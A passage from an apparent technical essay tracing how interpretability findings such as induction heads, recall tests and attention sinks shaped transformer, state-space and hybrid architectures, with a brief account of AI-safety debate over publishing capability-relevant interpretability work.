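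On artificial sequences, a one-layer model with this change learned induction perfectly, and faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice the parameters. Giving the ordinary model four layers didn't speed it up. When Xu and colleagues shrank the vectors to eight numbers, the ordinary model did very poorly. They argue that this matters in real models because an ordinary transformer must use space in each position's stream to keep a copy of the previous token, whether or not anything else needs it. The change made no difference on a task that needs memorised three-token phrases and no copying from context. This is a useful control because we would learn little about induction from a change that improved everything.

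Xu and colleagues then trained full language models. With 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the modified model averaged 38.6 on eight benchmarks and the ordinary model 36.5. With 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the averages were 38.8 and 38.1. The smaller modified model had reached 36.5 after 340 billion tokens, so by that measure it needed about a third fewer tokens to match the ordinary model. But benchmark scores this low fluctuate, and the ordinary model's average rose by more than two points in its last 80 billion tokens. The researchers ran most experiments only once, on private data, though at 1.5 billion parameters they repeated the comparison with five random seeds, and the modified model had a lower training loss each time.

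It is harder to establish whether the gain came through induction. The 2.9-billion-parameter model had 128 pairs of key and value heads. After training, only 17 leaned towards the induction pattern, pairing the previous token's key with the current token's value. In 102 pairs, the key and value came mainly from the same token. This doesn't contradict the induction explanation, because a model may need only a few induction heads. But the modification also made training more stable, which has no obvious connection to copying. At a very high learning rate, the ordinary model's training broke down with all five seeds, while the modified model's never did. Xu and colleagues think smoother training partly explains why the modified model's lead was larger at 2.9 billion parameters, where they used a high learning rate.

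Even so, this is the section's strongest example of a design that researchers derived from a circuit. They identified which part of an explained mechanism was resource-intensive and removed the need for those resources by adding 512 parameters to a 2.9-billion-parameter model.

### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu, then at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, proposed a more general version in 2025. A Canon layer adds to each position a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the three before it:

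$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

Here $h_{t-i}$ is the vector $i$ positions back, each $w_i$ is a learned list of weights, one for each entry of the vector, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A model can have these layers before attention, inside attention on the queries, keys and values, before the feed-forward part, and inside the feed-forward part. Using all four adds less than 0.2% to the parameters of a model with a billion or more. The layers are named after the musical canon, in which a melody returns after a delay. Allen-Zhu argues that attention, which ordinary transformers use even to fetch something from the adjacent token, is excessive for that task.

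Part 4.1 introduces Canon layers with the task that the induction circuit solves, which is completing a repeated pair. It explains that a transformer uses one attention layer to copy the first token into its neighbour and a second to retrieve the result. A Canon layer does the copying directly.

Allen-Zhu attributes Canon layers to his own earlier work on artificial grammars rather than to Anthropic's research. That work had shown that averaging the last few tokens did surprisingly well, and Canon layers generalise the averaging. He took the convolution, which computes the weighted sum, from Mamba and gated linear attention, two alternatives to ordinary attention, and traces it back to the H3 architecture. Anthropic's research may still have influenced Canon layers indirectly, because H3's designers tested their work on induction and recall tasks. The follow-up, *Physics of Language Models*,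 Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2025), cites neither Elhage nor Olsson and calls the repeated-pair example "only illustrative".

His experiments also suggest that saving the model a previous-token head accounts for only a small part of Canon layers' benefit. One of his artificial tasks gives the model a long list of links and asks where it will be after following a certain number of them. An ordinary 12-layer transformer scored near zero at four steps, while the same model with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-step questions right. The layers still helped when each link was 10 to 14 tokens long, far beyond their reach of four. Canon layers in the first block alone recovered only a little of the gain on such tasks, and most of it came from later layers. Even Canon layers with fixed random weights gave large improvements.

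The benefit was largely indistinguishable from the noise between runs at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the scale that most academic researchers can afford. It reappeared when Allen-Zhu trained much longer for Part 4.2. The table compares a Llama-style transformer with the same model plus Canon layers. The first score is an average over 13 standard benchmarks, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge and problem solving.

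| Parameters and training tokens | Benchmark average, without → with | MMLU, without → with | Fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | about 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | about 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | about 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | about 28% |

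In each of the four settings, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on the benchmark average. The saving in training time is somewhat smaller than the saving in tokens, because the layers slow each training step. The first, simple implementation slowed training by about 13%, which leaves a net saving of roughly 20% in training time at 8 billion parameters. A faster implementation cut the slowdown to 2 or 3% in a test on a 4-billion-parameter model. The modified models also used a different setting for encoding token positions, so the gain can't be attributed to the layers alone.

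This is good evidence that mixing neighbouring tokens with little computation makes training more efficient, even in models much larger than toy ones. Allen-Zhu also points to two open models from 2026, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), that include short convolutions of this kind. Their developers evidently thought the idea worth using at that scale, though that isn't the same as a controlled comparison at that size.

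### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contributors publish their code and keep any change that shortens the run. The contest is a good place to see how engineers use interpretability in practice, because they have no need to present a trick as a theory.

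The *modded-nanogpt* project, where contestants keep the shared code, lists a "smear module" that lets a token look back one position. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, Larry Dial explains that several heads in a transformer commonly become previous-token heads, and that attention is an inefficient way to look back one position. The module instead adds some of the previous token's vector to the current one before the layers begin. A small learned gate controls how much is added, using only the first 12 numbers of the token's embedding.

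This is again the first half of the induction circuit, and it is motivated by what trained heads do. Dial's explanation depends on knowing that previous-token heads exist and what they are for, but not on the rest of the circuit or on anything in Olsson and colleagues' study of training. Researchers had reported previous-token heads in several language models before anyone described induction heads.

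A later entry is closer to the smeared key. It shifts part of each key forward by one position to enable induction in one layer, according to the comment beside the code. The contributor applied the shift only in the layers with long attention windows, reasoning that those layers do most of the induction. Knowledge of the circuit therefore guided both what to change and where. Applying the shift to every layer gave the lowest loss, but the extra time wasn't worth it.

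The measured gains are small. *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) fixed a mistake about which parts of the key to shift, which made the run half a second faster. That figure covers only the fix, not the full benefit of the shift. A different idea in the same update, a large lookup table with an entry for each pair of neighbouring tokens, saved 5.1 seconds. The whole update, which included some other adjustments, cut training from 1,765 steps to 1,600.

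Some of these ideas may spread to much larger models. Allen-Zhu cites a 2026 post on the architecture of Marin, the 535-billion-parameter model with short convolutions on its keys. The post's author is also named Larry Dial.

### Engram's lookup memory

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, developed the lookup table much further. Its Engram module stores common phrases from the training data, taking over an early job that attention otherwise has to do. Engram doesn't imitate an induction head, which copies from the text at hand, but DeepSeek cites interpretability findings among its reasons for building it.

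*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that transformers have no built-in way to look something up, so they must reconstruct familiar phrases by computation. Its main example comes from Patchscopes, a 2024 interpretability method that gets a model to put one of its own internal vectors into words. Applied to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the method produced a description of Wales in the first three layers, then of the title "Princess of Wales", and of Diana herself only at layer 6. Cheng and colleagues consider those layers wasted because a lookup table could supply the same information.

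Engram uses a fixed formula to turn the last two or three tokens into an address, then fetches the vectors stored there. A gate compares these vectors with the current residual stream and suppresses them if they don't fit the context. Because the addresses depend only on the tokens, the computer can fetch the entries in advance from ordinary memory. Doing this with a table of 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3%.

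Both models in the comparison had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them for each token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. For Engram, the team removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer and used their parameters for the table. The score on MMLU rose from 57.4 to 60.4, and the score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, rose from 50.9 to 55.9. On a test that hides several facts in a long text and asks for all of them, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 97.0%.

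Cheng and colleagues also used interpretability tools afterwards to see why it worked. The vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the ordinary one, as the Diana example would suggest if the table really saves early layers some work. In a smaller model, the best single place for the table was layer 2, and it helped less further up. With the table switched off, the large model kept only 29 to 44% of its performance on factual questions but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. (This test is a little unfair, because the model had never trained without the table.)

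Interpretability gave Cheng and colleagues a reason to expect a benefit and a rough idea of where the table should go, but not the table itself. Counting short runs of tokens is one of the oldest methods in language modelling, and they list several earlier neural networks that stored vectors for such runs, including N-Grammer in 2022. They found the best location and size for the table by trying many. Interpretability gets credit for motivating the experiment, though it is hard to say whether the team would have skipped it without the Diana example.

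### Designs that came first without the circuit

The strongest evidence against crediting the induction circuit is that an automated search found much the same change before the circuit was public. Google researchers published the search in *Primer* (So, Mańke et al., 2021) that September, three months before Elhage and colleagues described induction heads. The search represented the transformer as a short program of basic operations, made random changes to it, and kept the versions that reached the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. It tried about 25,000 candidates.

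Two of the surviving changes accounted for most of the improvement. One squares the output of the feed-forward layer's nonlinear function. The other adds a short convolution to the queries, keys and values of every head, so that each token's query, key and value also include information from the two tokens before it. The ordinary design needed 4.2 times as much compute to match the new one at 500 million parameters, and about three times as much at 1.9 billion.

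Primer's convolution contains KV shifting as a special case. The two are identical if, throughout a head, the convolution's weights are $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and 0 on keys and $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and 0 on values, and its weights on queries leave the queries unchanged. The search therefore found a more general form of the idea three years earlier, without a theory of what it was for. However, So and colleagues found that the squared function was the more effective of the two changes, so the convolution can't account for the whole saving.

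RWKV, an architecture that does without ordinary attention, has a similar component. It mixes each token with the previous one before each of its main operations, a step its developers call token shift. Bo Peng, RWKV's creator, released code with the shift in August 2021, also before the circuit was public. Xu and colleagues cite RWKV as one example of a long tradition of combining neighbouring inputs, which also includes work on images, video and speech.

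This bears on Olah's 2019 question of whether design based on understanding could beat automated search. For this change, search found it first. But search also kept many useless changes, such as multiplying some internal values by −1.12, which So and colleagues had to identify and remove by hand. Xu and colleagues used the circuit to design a leaner version and predict which tasks would benefit. The leaner version saves almost nothing in practice, since a short convolution is already a tiny part of a large model, and nobody in these studies compared the two versions directly.

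Understanding may have mattered more for adoption. Primer had been public, with code, since 2021, but several years later Allen-Zhu wrote that most architectures still lacked this kind of mixing. A result from an automated search is easy to ignore if nobody can explain why it works, especially when researchers can't distinguish a real gain from noise in small experiments. The induction circuit provided an explanation that engineers could understand quickly, and at least one used it for the speedrun's key shift. However, Allen-Zhu's own evidence came from artificial tasks and then more than a million GPU-hours of training runs, and it would have been just as persuasive without any interpretability research on attention heads.

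## Recall tests and the design of alternatives to attention

Some engineers who read the induction-head papers wanted to replace attention rather than improve it, because attention takes a great deal of computation on long texts. Substitutes that needed less computation existed, but they made worse language models, and it wasn't clear why. From late 2022, a group of researchers centred on Stanford used small tests modelled on induction heads to find out what the substitutes lacked, and then designed layers that could pass the tests. Several large released models now contain layers of this general kind, so it matters how much of the design came from interpretability.

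### The cost of a long text

An attention head compares each token's query with the key of every token so far, and each comparison gives a score. A text of 2,000 tokens therefore needs about 2 million scores per head. A text of 200,000 tokens, 100 times as long, needs about 20 billion, or 10,000 times as many.

Generating text also takes memory. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the model stores their keys and values in a KV cache. For example, if a model has 32 layers and stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each in every layer, at two bytes per number, its cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 52 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. Many current models shrink their keys and values, but the cache still grows with the length of the text.

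A state space model replaces the cache with a running state of fixed size. The idea comes from control theory in the 1960s. At position $i$ the layer receives an input $u_i$, updates its state $x$ and produces an output $y_i$:

$$x_i = A\,x_{i-1} + B\,u_i, \qquad y_i = C\,x_i$$

The matrix $A$ controls how the old state fades or changes, $B$ controls how the input enters the state, and $C$ controls what the layer reads out of it. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

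In training, when the whole text is available at once, the layer doesn't have to go through it token by token. Substituting the first equation into itself gives

$$y_i = CB\,u_i + CAB\,u_{i-1} + CA^2B\,u_{i-2} + \dots$$

This is a convolution, a weighted sum of the earlier inputs. A fast Fourier transform can compute it for $N$ tokens in roughly $N \log N$ steps instead of $N^2$. The drawback is that the weight on an earlier token depends only on how far back the token is, not on the token's content.

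### Why a fixed state struggles with recall

In an associative recall test, a model might read "a 2 b 3 c 4 a" and have to return 2, the value paired with "a". An attention layer with suitable keys can look up the earlier "a" and copy the 2, because it has kept every pair separately.

A fixed state has to hold all the pairs at once. A simple way to do this is linear attention, a relative of the state space model that drops the softmax. It multiplies each value by its key vector and adds the result to the state. To look up a key, it multiplies the state by the key. Let the state be two numbers long, with keys $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$. After the first two pairs the state is

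$$2\,(1,0) + 3\,(0,1) = (2, 3)$$

and looking up "a" correctly gives 2. But there is no third direction at right angles to the others, so "c" has to overlap with them. If its key is $(0.6, 0.8)$, adding the pair "c 4" changes the state to $(4.4, 6.2)$. Looking up "a" now gives 4.4.

This is the same interference that superposition causes, and a larger state reduces it. A better rule for writing to the state can't remove the limit on how much the state can store. A thousand independent pairs whose values come from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens contain 13,000 bits of information, and the state has to hold all of them.

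A second weakness, unrelated to size, is that an ordinary state space model uses the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ for every token. The layer therefore can't store a name and skip the filler around it, or detect that the current token matches an earlier one. The researchers worked on this weakness first.

### H3 and its two tests

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, asked why state space models did well on audio and time series but badly on text. They trained two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction test, a special token appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. The recall test is the task described above, with sequences of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 10.

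Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did poorly. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models lacked two abilities, remembering the token that comes after a particular event and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to have both:

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\bigl(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\bigr)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are projections of the input, as in attention, and $\odot$ is again entry-by-entry multiplication. The shift part is a state space model that stores the last few inputs. The diagonal part is a second state space model, which can keep its input for the rest of the text.

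In the sequence "a 2 b 3 a", one head of this layer handles the key "a". At "2", the shift outputs the previous token, "a", and multiplying by the value passes the 2 into long-term memory. At "3", the previous token was "b", so this head multiplies the value by zero and stores nothing. At the final "a", the query is non-zero, so the last multiplication outputs the stored 2. The induction circuit needs two attention layers to do this, but here one layer is enough because the shift does the job of the previous-token head. Fu and colleagues' worked construction uses a separate head for each key, so the number of heads grows with the number of keys.

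*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, the paper that introduced H3, credits Anthropic's research in several places. It takes the idea that recall tasks matter from Olsson and colleagues, and its appendix sketches how two attention layers solve recall, "inspired by the construction" in their paper, noting that the first layer approximates a shift. It also says that work on the mechanistic basis of language models informed the design of H3 and the choice of tests. But it overstates the finding it relied on. It says Olsson and colleagues argued that solving such tasks accounts for most of transformers' in-context learning, although their evidence for large models was only correlational.

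The table shows the test accuracies together with the perplexity of 125-million-parameter language models trained on 50 billion tokens. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Layer | Induction test (%) | Recall test (%) | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
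| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

H3 removed most of the gap to the transformer, which is good evidence that the tests had identified a real cause of it. But the tests didn't predict perplexity precisely, since Gated State Spaces scored below S4D on both and still had the lower perplexity. A bigger problem is that with two attention layers added (last column), the model that had failed the induction test was almost as good as H3, and both beat the transformer. Building recall into a model's other layers helps much less when the model has a little attention to do the recall.

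Fu and colleagues scaled up the version with two attention layers. At 2.7 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size that another group had trained earlier. At 1.3 billion parameters, it generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. These comparisons are less controlled than the small ones, and some of the speed came from new GPU code for the Fourier transforms, which was not based on interpretability research.

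### Hyena and harder tests

Two months later, in *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) tried to replace attention entirely. They used tests they describe as grounded in mechanistic interpretability to identify three properties of attention worth copying. The way attention mixes tokens depends on the input, its parameter count doesn't grow with the length of the text, and it can use information from any distance back.

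Their layer alternates long convolutions with multiplication by projections of the input:

$$z^{n+1}_t = x^n_t\,(h^n * z^n)_t$$

Here $z^1$ is the value, each $x^n$ is another projection of the input, each $h^n$ is a convolution filter as long as the text, and $*$ is convolution. H3 is the special case with two rounds. A small network generates the filters, so a longer text needs no extra parameters. Poli and colleagues chose this way of making filters after comparing several ways on the recall test. They used longer sequences and larger vocabularies than Fu and colleagues had, reasoning that a vocabulary of 10 shows only whether a model can do recall at all.

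On sequences of 131,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena model got 97.2% of recall questions right, and the other attention-free models, including H3, got less than 3%. The transformer got 26.7% at 64,000 tokens and ran out of memory at 131,000. Attention can look up one pair among many, so the 26.7% score probably reflects how hard it is to train a small transformer on such long sequences, rather than a limit on what attention can represent.

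Hyena, with 355 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens, reached a perplexity of 9.2, compared with the transformer's 9.1, using 18% less compute (rounded to 20% in the paper). All of the saving came from not computing attention scores, and there was almost no saving at 125 million parameters. Hyena was 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens, but slower on those below about 4,000. Still, the models ranked in the same order on the artificial tasks as on the Pile, and it seemed that attention might no longer be necessary.

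### Mamba and selection

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) thought H3 and Hyena had solved only part of the problem. Both multiply by a projection of the input at each position separately, so this multiplication can't change how information travels between positions. Gu and Dao argued that a good layer must compress the text into a small state, so it must be able to select what to keep.

They motivated this with two tests, the induction test and selective copying. In selective copying, a model must reproduce certain tokens in order while ignoring filler that appears at random intervals. A fixed convolution can copy a token from exactly 20 places back, but fails if the distance keeps changing.

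Gu and Dao's remedy was to compute $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ from the current token. In slightly simplified form:

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t$$

Because $A$ is negative, the exponential is near one when $\Delta_t$ is near zero, so the model keeps the old state $h_{t-1}$ and the current token $x_t$ has little effect. When $\Delta_t$ is large, the exponential is near zero and the current token replaces the old state. This change raised accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0% in an otherwise plain model. H3 scored 57.0% and Hyena 30.1%.

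On the induction test, Gu and Dao trained models on sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Mamba remained perfect up to a million tokens, while no other model stayed accurate beyond twice the training length. Memory limits meant they could test the attention models only up to 16,384 tokens. The task requires a model to remember one token and ignore everything else, so the result shows that Mamba can select what to remember but reveals little about how many things it can store.

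As a language model, Mamba matched a strong modern transformer at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters. A 2.8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.3% on a set of standard tasks, compared with 59.1% for a Pythia transformer of the same size trained on the same data and 61.7% for a Pythia model more than twice as large. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as a similar transformer. Because its weights depend on the token, it can't use the convolution shortcut. Much of the achievement was a new GPU algorithm that made the step-by-step version fast, and neither test would have helped with designing that algorithm.

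### Zoology finds what the tests had missed

In *Zoology*, published in the same month as *Mamba*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) returned to testing models on real text. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data, and found that the best models built from convolutions and gates (H3, Hyena and RWKV) still had higher (worse) perplexity than attention models, by up to 2.1 points.

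To find which tokens caused the gap, they singled out those that complete a pair already seen in the same text, such as "Rice" in the second occurrence of "Tim Rice", and excluded pairs common enough in training for a model to have memorised them. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text and accounted for 82% of the gap on average. At 360 million parameters, for example, Hyena's perplexity on them was 3.83 and the transformer's was 1.98. On all other tokens the figures were 10.75 and 10.62. A transformer with 70 million parameters did better on the repeated pairs than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

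The 82% figure depends on a rough rule for deciding which tokens need recall and averages over quite different models. At 360 million parameters, recall explained all of RWKV's gap but only about two thirds of H3's. Even so, recall is a single skill that clearly explains most of the gap, even though H3 and Hyena were thought to have mastered it.

The earlier tests had been too easy. They asked one question, at the end of the sequence, with a vocabulary smaller than the model's vectors. Real text calls for many recalls at many distances. Arora and colleagues therefore designed multi-query associative recall:

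In one example of a recall test, a model reads "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", followed by the queries A, C, F, E and B. The model must answer 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

The tests used a vocabulary of 8,192 and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Attention models solved the task at every length with vectors of 64 numbers. Convolution models scored above 90% only when their vectors were at least as long as the sequence. Their filters are the same for every text, so they need longer vectors to cover each distance at which a match might occur, whereas attention finds a match by comparing contents. Recurrent models whose weights depend on the input do better, but Arora and colleagues proved that their state must still grow with the number of pairs to be recalled.

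They also tested the diagnosis by repairing the fault. They started from a simple convolution model and put attention into three of its layers, varying which tokens could use it. At about 360 million parameters:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 |
| Convolutions only | 11.01 |
| Attention on randomly chosen tokens | 12.94 |
| Attention only on tokens that had occurred before | 9.54 |
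| Attention on 256 positions per text, chosen by the model | 9.59 |
| Attention on all tokens | 8.59 |

Applying attention only to tokens that might need recall closed nearly the whole gap, while applying it to random tokens made performance worse. This is the most convincing experiment in this line of work because it shows that the attention layers are used for recall. Applying attention to all tokens in those three layers beat the transformer with 18% less compute, though the compute required still grows with the square of the text's length.

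Arora and colleagues did all of this by comparing losses on different kinds of token, without needing to examine a circuit. Researchers could have made that comparison at any time. However, Arora and colleagues cite Anthropic's papers for the claim that recall predicts in-context learning, and they classify their work as mechanistic interpretability. The induction-head research helped to suggest where to look. It had also encouraged researchers to trust a toy test that, for about a year, made the new layers look closer to attention than they were.

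### A screening method for architectures

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, turned the tests into a routine for screening new designs, which they call mechanistic architecture design, or MAD. An engineer trains a tiny two-block version of each candidate on six tasks, each of which takes minutes:

- ordinary recall with many queries
- recall in which keys and values are several tokens long
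- recall with irrelevant tokens in between
- selective copying
- compression of a whole sequence into one token, from which a feed-forward layer must recover it
- memorisation of fixed pairs that never change between texts

The compression task comes directly from interpretability research, which had found that early layers often gather the tokens of a multi-token word or phrase into the position of its last token. For a fair comparison, all designs with a fixed-size state have the same state size. A design's score on a task is its average over a range of difficulty levels, using the best training settings found for each level.

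Poli and colleagues screened 21 designs. Those that alternated different kinds of layer beat all the uniform ones, with accuracy about 8% higher on average. To check whether these small tests predict performance in real language models, the team then trained more than 500 of them, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Among successive versions of Hyena, those with higher average test scores had lower perplexity at every compute budget tried. The best mixed designs had up to 20% lower perplexity than the strongest earlier designs for the same compute. The best share of attention layers in a Hyena model, among those they tried, was 25%.

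If minutes of training can replace weeks, research speeds up in a way that rarely leaves a public record. But the evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests. The relationship was clean among versions of one architecture, which the team had improved step by step with the same tests, but noisier across different families. Scores on the memorisation task predicted nothing, perhaps because all the designs did about equally well on it. The method also can't judge designs whose benefits appear only in deep networks. The main recommendation, to mix attention with layers that need less computation, wasn't new. Fu and colleagues noted in 2022 that earlier work on Gated State Spaces had already found that such mixtures work.

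### Hybrids in released models

Mixtures have since spread to large models. In 2024 Nvidia researchers compared 8-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Models made only of Mamba-style layers matched the transformer on many tasks but fell behind on those that need copying, such as looking up a number in a phone book supplied in the prompt. A hybrid in which 7% of the layers were attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. This is roughly what Arora and colleagues' experiments on models less than a twentieth of the size would predict. Nvidia used the same design for its Nemotron-H models (2025), which it reported ran up to three times as fast as comparable transformers, and kept the hybrid design for Nemotron 3.

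The Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot AI chose a different recurrent layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025), with 80 billion parameters, uses Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers and a gated form of attention in the rest. Alibaba kept this pattern in Qwen3.5 (2026), which has 397 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi Linear (2025), with 48 billion parameters, uses a refinement of Gated DeltaNet, also in three quarters of its layers.

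Gated DeltaNet combines a forgetting mechanism like Mamba's with the delta rule, which reduces the interference in the example with "a", "b" and "c". Before storing a pair, the layer looks up its key in the state and adds only the difference between the correct value and the result. With the state at $(2, 3)$, looking up "c" returns $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6$. The correct value is 4, so the layer adds $0.4 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, and the state becomes $(2.24, 3.32)$. Looking up "c" now returns 4, and looking up "a" returns 2.24, compared with 4.4 after plain addition.

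Recall tests were part of how these layers came into use. The researchers who made the delta rule run efficiently on GPUs in 2024 reported results on multi-query recall and the MAD tasks. Moonshot also tested its own layer on multi-query recall, and the layer learned the task faster than Gated DeltaNet did. Alibaba reported that Gated DeltaNet was better at in-context learning than Mamba-2.

Moonshot's measurements are the most informative because it trained a full-attention model with the same recipe for comparison. Kimi Linear did better than that model on most benchmarks, cut the KV cache by up to 75% (as expected if only a quarter of the layers need one), and generated text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens. Alibaba reported that Qwen3-Next had more than ten times the throughput of its older 32-billion-parameter model on long texts, but Qwen3-Next uses only 3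 billion parameters per token, which would make it much faster with any kind of attention.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, released a large hybrid model in 2025 but returned to full attention for its next one. It said the hybrid had shown weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale, which simple recall tests had not revealed.

### How much credit interpretability deserves

Recall tests are much older than induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace them to work on associative memory from 1969 and to the network that John Hopfield designed for the same purpose in 1982. By 2014, researchers were testing recurrent networks on an artificial version of the task, and Fu and colleagues took their recall test from a 2016 paper on recurrent networks with fast-changing weights. The delta rule dates from 1960, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's group applied it to linear attention in early 2021, months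 before Anthropic described the induction circuit. Gu and Dao point out that selection is related to the gates that recurrent networks have used since the 1990s.

The citations of the induction-head research also come from a small group of researchers. Tri Dao worked on H3, Hyena and Mamba, and Michael Poli worked on Hyena, *Zoology* and MAD. The citations are therefore closer to one group's repeated account of its influences than to agreement among independent teams.

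The recall tests aren't strictly mechanistic interpretability either, because they score only a model's answers. But interpretability gave researchers a reason to think that such an artificial task mattered for language, at a time when the tests might have seemed left over from work on older networks. It also gave Fu and colleagues an account of how attention solves the task, which the shift in H3 follows closely. Mamba later used a short convolution in the same role, although Google's automated search had already found a similar component in 2021.

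Without the induction-head papers, the field would plausibly still have arrived at hybrids of attention and recurrent layers, perhaps some months later. Attention's computational demands gave engineers a strong reason to keep looking for alternatives, people were already mixing the two kinds of layer, and anyone who compared losses token by token would have found the recall problem.

H3 nevertheless alarmed some people in AI safety. In a 2023 post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Magdalena Wache called it a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical, and noted that Hyena's designers had also acknowledged the same line of research. She doubted that either paper would bring advanced AI much closer, and thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. But the case made her take the risks of publishing more seriously. She suggested that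 researchers might learn from the military how to share work without making it public, but conceded that secrecy would slow safety progress too.

Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, replied that other papers had also credited interpretability for capability advances, but that as far as he knew, none of these advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or held up at larger scale. He cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more compute usually outperform structure that people build into AI systems. He also granted that a single exception could have a very large effect, so past failures aren't very reassuring. Another participant objected that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment, even though far more papers had tried to use it for capabilities than for alignment.

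Chan was probably right in 2023, since H3 and Hyena never displaced attention and no leading model of the time used them. His reply no longer holds in general. Recurrent layers whose designers used these tests now make up most of the token-mixing layers in Qwen3.5, one of the strongest open models at its release, and they still save memory and time at hundreds of billions of parameters. It is unknown whether the best closed models use such layers, because their developers don't publish the designs. Chan's narrower point is easier to defend, because interpretability contributed only a well-chosen test and part of one early design to these models, and it would be hard to show that any of them needed that contribution.

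## Attention sinks, outlier activations and specialised heads

Hybrid models save memory by replacing most of their attention layers. Other researchers looked inside ordinary transformers and noticed that many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token of a text, that a few activations in the residual stream are extremely large, and that only a small share of heads retrieve information from much earlier in the text. These findings helped produce models that need less memory or train more stably. It is less clear whether this work was mechanistic interpretability, because several of the people involved were engineers trying to fix a fault.

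### A head with nothing to add

Softmax makes an attention head's weights add up to one, so the head passes something on even when no earlier token is relevant. Suppose a head can see four tokens and none matches its query. If their scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 25%, whether the scores are all 0 or all −100. The head then adds an average of four irrelevant values to the residual stream.

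A trained model can avoid this by giving the first token a high score. With scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first token's weight is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 3} \approx 0.948$$

and each of the others gets about 0.017. If the model has also learned a value close to zero for the first token, the head adds almost nothing. The first token is convenient for this because every later token can attend to it. Researchers call a token that collects unneeded attention an attention sink.

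One can also change the formula, by adding one to the denominator:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Now if all four scores are −4, the weights add up to only 7%, so the head adds very little even without a sink. If one score rises to 4, that token gets a weight of 98%, so the change barely weakens a real match. The programmer Evan Miller proposed this version in a blog post, *Attention Is Off By One* (2023), where he objected that ordinary attention doesn't let a head abstain.

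Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues had already described this pattern in *What Does BERT Look at* (2019). They found that heads in BERT, an early language model from Google, put a surprising amount of attention on full stops and on a token that separates passages. They argued that this attention served as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. They published the work at a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks, so it is fair to credit interpretability researchers with the observation.

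### StreamingLLM and the first four tokens

In the summer of 2023, Guangxuan Xiao, an intern at Meta, was trying to make a language model handle conversations longer than the texts it had trained on. A sliding window limits memory by keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but models began to produce nonsense as soon as the first few tokens left the window. Xiao plotted where Llama-2's heads attended and found that, above the bottom two layers, they attended heavily to the start of the text, whatever it contained.

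The small example shows why the window failed. Without the first token, the three remaining scores are all 0, and each weight rises from 1.7% to 33%. The head then adds three irrelevant values at 19 times their previous strength, and the same thing happens in many other heads at once.

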